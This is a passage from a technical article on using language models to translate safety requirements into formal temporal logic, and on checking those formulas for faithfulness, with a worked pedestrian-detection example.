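Their illustrative example has a different problem. Under its rule, a moving car is safe if the gap to the car ahead is below 5. A run with a gap of 4.2 fails and one with 4.0 passes, so the limit is revised to 4.1. The new rule follows the grammar and fits both runs, but a rule under which a shorter gap is safer makes no sense for preventing collisions.

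A type checker can enforce more of the meaning than a grammar can. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft dangerous traffic scenarios in STL. Each clause must name the vehicle it controls and the vehicles it may take into account. The tested car may respond to the attacking vehicle only once the attack has begun. The checker returns any violations to the model to fix. The drafts led to at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. The checker can prevent a response from beginning before the attack, but the draft still has to define when the attack begins.

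Equivalence checks compare what formulas mean, regardless of how they are written. Saha and colleagues' system gets four draft formulas from two language models and searches for short runs on which the drafts disagree. One model then judges whether each run fits the English text, and both models revise their drafts accordingly. If all four drafts contain the same mistake, the system finds no disagreement and stops. Saha and colleagues accept this because, in their tests, the drafts were much more likely to agree on a correct formula than on a wrong one.

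Another check tests a draft formula against fixed safety rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a system that does this, AutoSafeLTL, in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*. A program checks whether every run permitted by the draft also obeys the rules. If not, it returns a counterexample, which a language model uses to repair the draft. At first 98% of the drafts broke a rule, and after repair none did. But as training shifted the model's priority towards obeying the rules, the share of formulas that preserved the user's instruction fell from 94.7% to 91.1%.

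A self-contradictory formula also passes this check, because it allows no runs and therefore none that break a rule. AutoSafeLTL's worked example has the opposite fault. The repaired formula is supposed to add a restriction about driving straight for 200 m, but the added part, "eventually straight for 200 m, or never straight for 200 m", is true of every run.

Wang and colleagues' system withholds a translation when confidence in it is low. It translates the formula back into English and compares the result with the original sentence. It also translates the sentence five times and checks whether the formulas agree. With a risk limit of 10%, it accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. The limit applies to the share of all sentences whose translations are accepted but wrong, so as many as 29% of the accepted translations could be wrong.

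Repeated translation misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. Even when all the repetitions agreed, 37.5% of the formulas were wrong. The 10% limit holds only if new sentences resemble those used to set the acceptance threshold. When Wang and colleagues switched to easier or harder sentences, the rate of accepted errors rose to between 11% and 15%. A filter for unfamiliar sentences brought it back under 10% in four of six cases. A car maker would therefore need a set of its own requirements with correct translations to set the threshold.

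### One sentence about pedestrians

Consider the requirement "The perception component shall detect pedestrians in the vehicle's path in a timely manner and with high accuracy."

FRET has no field for "in a timely manner", so an engineer has to replace that phrase. For the car in the first example, which is travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 30 m ahead, the FRET sentence could be "Upon pedestrian in path and distance ≤ 30 m, Perception shall within 0.8 seconds satisfy pedestrian reported and position error ≤ 0.5 m."

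A language model that sees only the English sentence may well return

G ( pedestrian in path → F pedestrian detected )

This has the same form as the weaker formula for the star tracker. With a template and a list of signals, the model could produce the same sentence as the engineer. It might also put in 0.5 s or 1 s because such values are common. Whichever route the team takes, the English sentence leaves these decisions open:

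| Decision | Possible answers | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The number for "timely" | 0.89 s at 50 km/h or 0.36 s at 60 km/h, for a pedestrian 30 m ahead | A later report leaves too little distance to stop |
| When the clock starts | When the pedestrian enters the path, becomes visible or comes within 30 m | If they are standing in the road 200 m ahead, the deadline may pass before the camera can make them out |
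| The signal for "in the vehicle's path" | The ground truth or the component's own object list | With the object list, a missed pedestrian never triggers the requirement |
| The signal for "detect" | Any reported object or an object of the class "pedestrian" | In Tempe, the software tracked the woman but never classified her as a pedestrian |
| The meaning of "high accuracy" | A position error of at most 0.5 m or a detection probability of at least 0.9 | The crossing study limits the position error, and the dressing study sets a probability |
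| Which pedestrians | At least one or every one | With a single signal, "pedestrian reported", one detection covers a whole group |

Other documents can answer some of these questions. A language model with access to the hazard analysis and the braking data could calculate the 0.89 s, but somebody still has to decide whether 50 km/h and 30 m are the right speed and distance.

### Checking that a formula is faithful

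A formula is well formed if it follows the grammar of its language, which a program can check immediately. It is faithful if it holds on exactly the runs that the people who wrote the requirement would accept. No program can check faithfulness on its own, because their intention isn't fully written down anywhere.

Example runs make the question easier because few safety engineers can read a nested formula reliably, but most can tell whether a particular run should pass. The table shows the results of applying the "upon" and "whenever" versions of the pedestrian requirement to example runs, with a deadline of 0.8 s at 10 frames a second. From time zero, the pedestrian is in the path and within 30 m, and any reported position is accurate.

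| Run | "Upon" | "Whenever" | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported from 0.3 s onwards | Satisfied | Satisfied | Yes |
| Reported in one frame at 0.3 s, then missed for 3 s | Satisfied | Violated | No |
| Reported in every eighth frame | Satisfied | Satisfied | No |
| Never reported, but leaves the path after 0.5 s | Violated | Violated | The team has to decide |

The two versions give different results on the second run, and a program that compares formulas would find that run automatically. The third run shows that both versions are too weak. Comparing them would not reveal this, so someone has to think of the run or find it in a recording.

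To assess the formulas for 106 sections of the Virginia driving code, Saha and colleagues generated one of the shortest runs that violated each formula and asked human raters whether it broke the law. The raters said it did for 89 sections (84%). This test can reveal a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that permits something illegal. For example, a formula that requires a driver to "eventually" make way for an ambulance permits a long delay, but it could still pass because a driver who never makes way also breaks the law. Reviewers therefore need to see permitted runs as well, preferably ones that only just satisfy the formula.

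Another check is to have several people translate each requirement independently. In the spacecraft study, each expert translated the requirements alone before the group compared the results. If two formulas for the same sentence are not equivalent, a program can generate a run that satisfies one and violates the other, and the people who wrote the requirement can decide which formula is right. This works better if the translators have different backgrounds, because people, like language models, can misread a sentence in the same way.

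Review in the dressing study included ten hours of clarification, about four minutes per requirement, while the 30 hours in the aircraft study come to almost an hour and a half per requirement. The figures aren't directly comparable because the ten hours exclude the researchers' own work. Both teams included experts in formal logic, yet the 0.9 that had no effect and the 0.99% were both published.

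It is easy to miss that the 0.9 has no effect, because it appears in both the English requirement and the formula. A tester can check by replacing 0.9 with 0.5. If the verdict stays the same for every model of the robot, the number has no effect. The same test works for any bound in a perception formula. If raising the deadline from 0.8 s to 8 s doesn't change the verdict for any recorded drive, either the formula ignores the deadline or the recordings contain no late detections.
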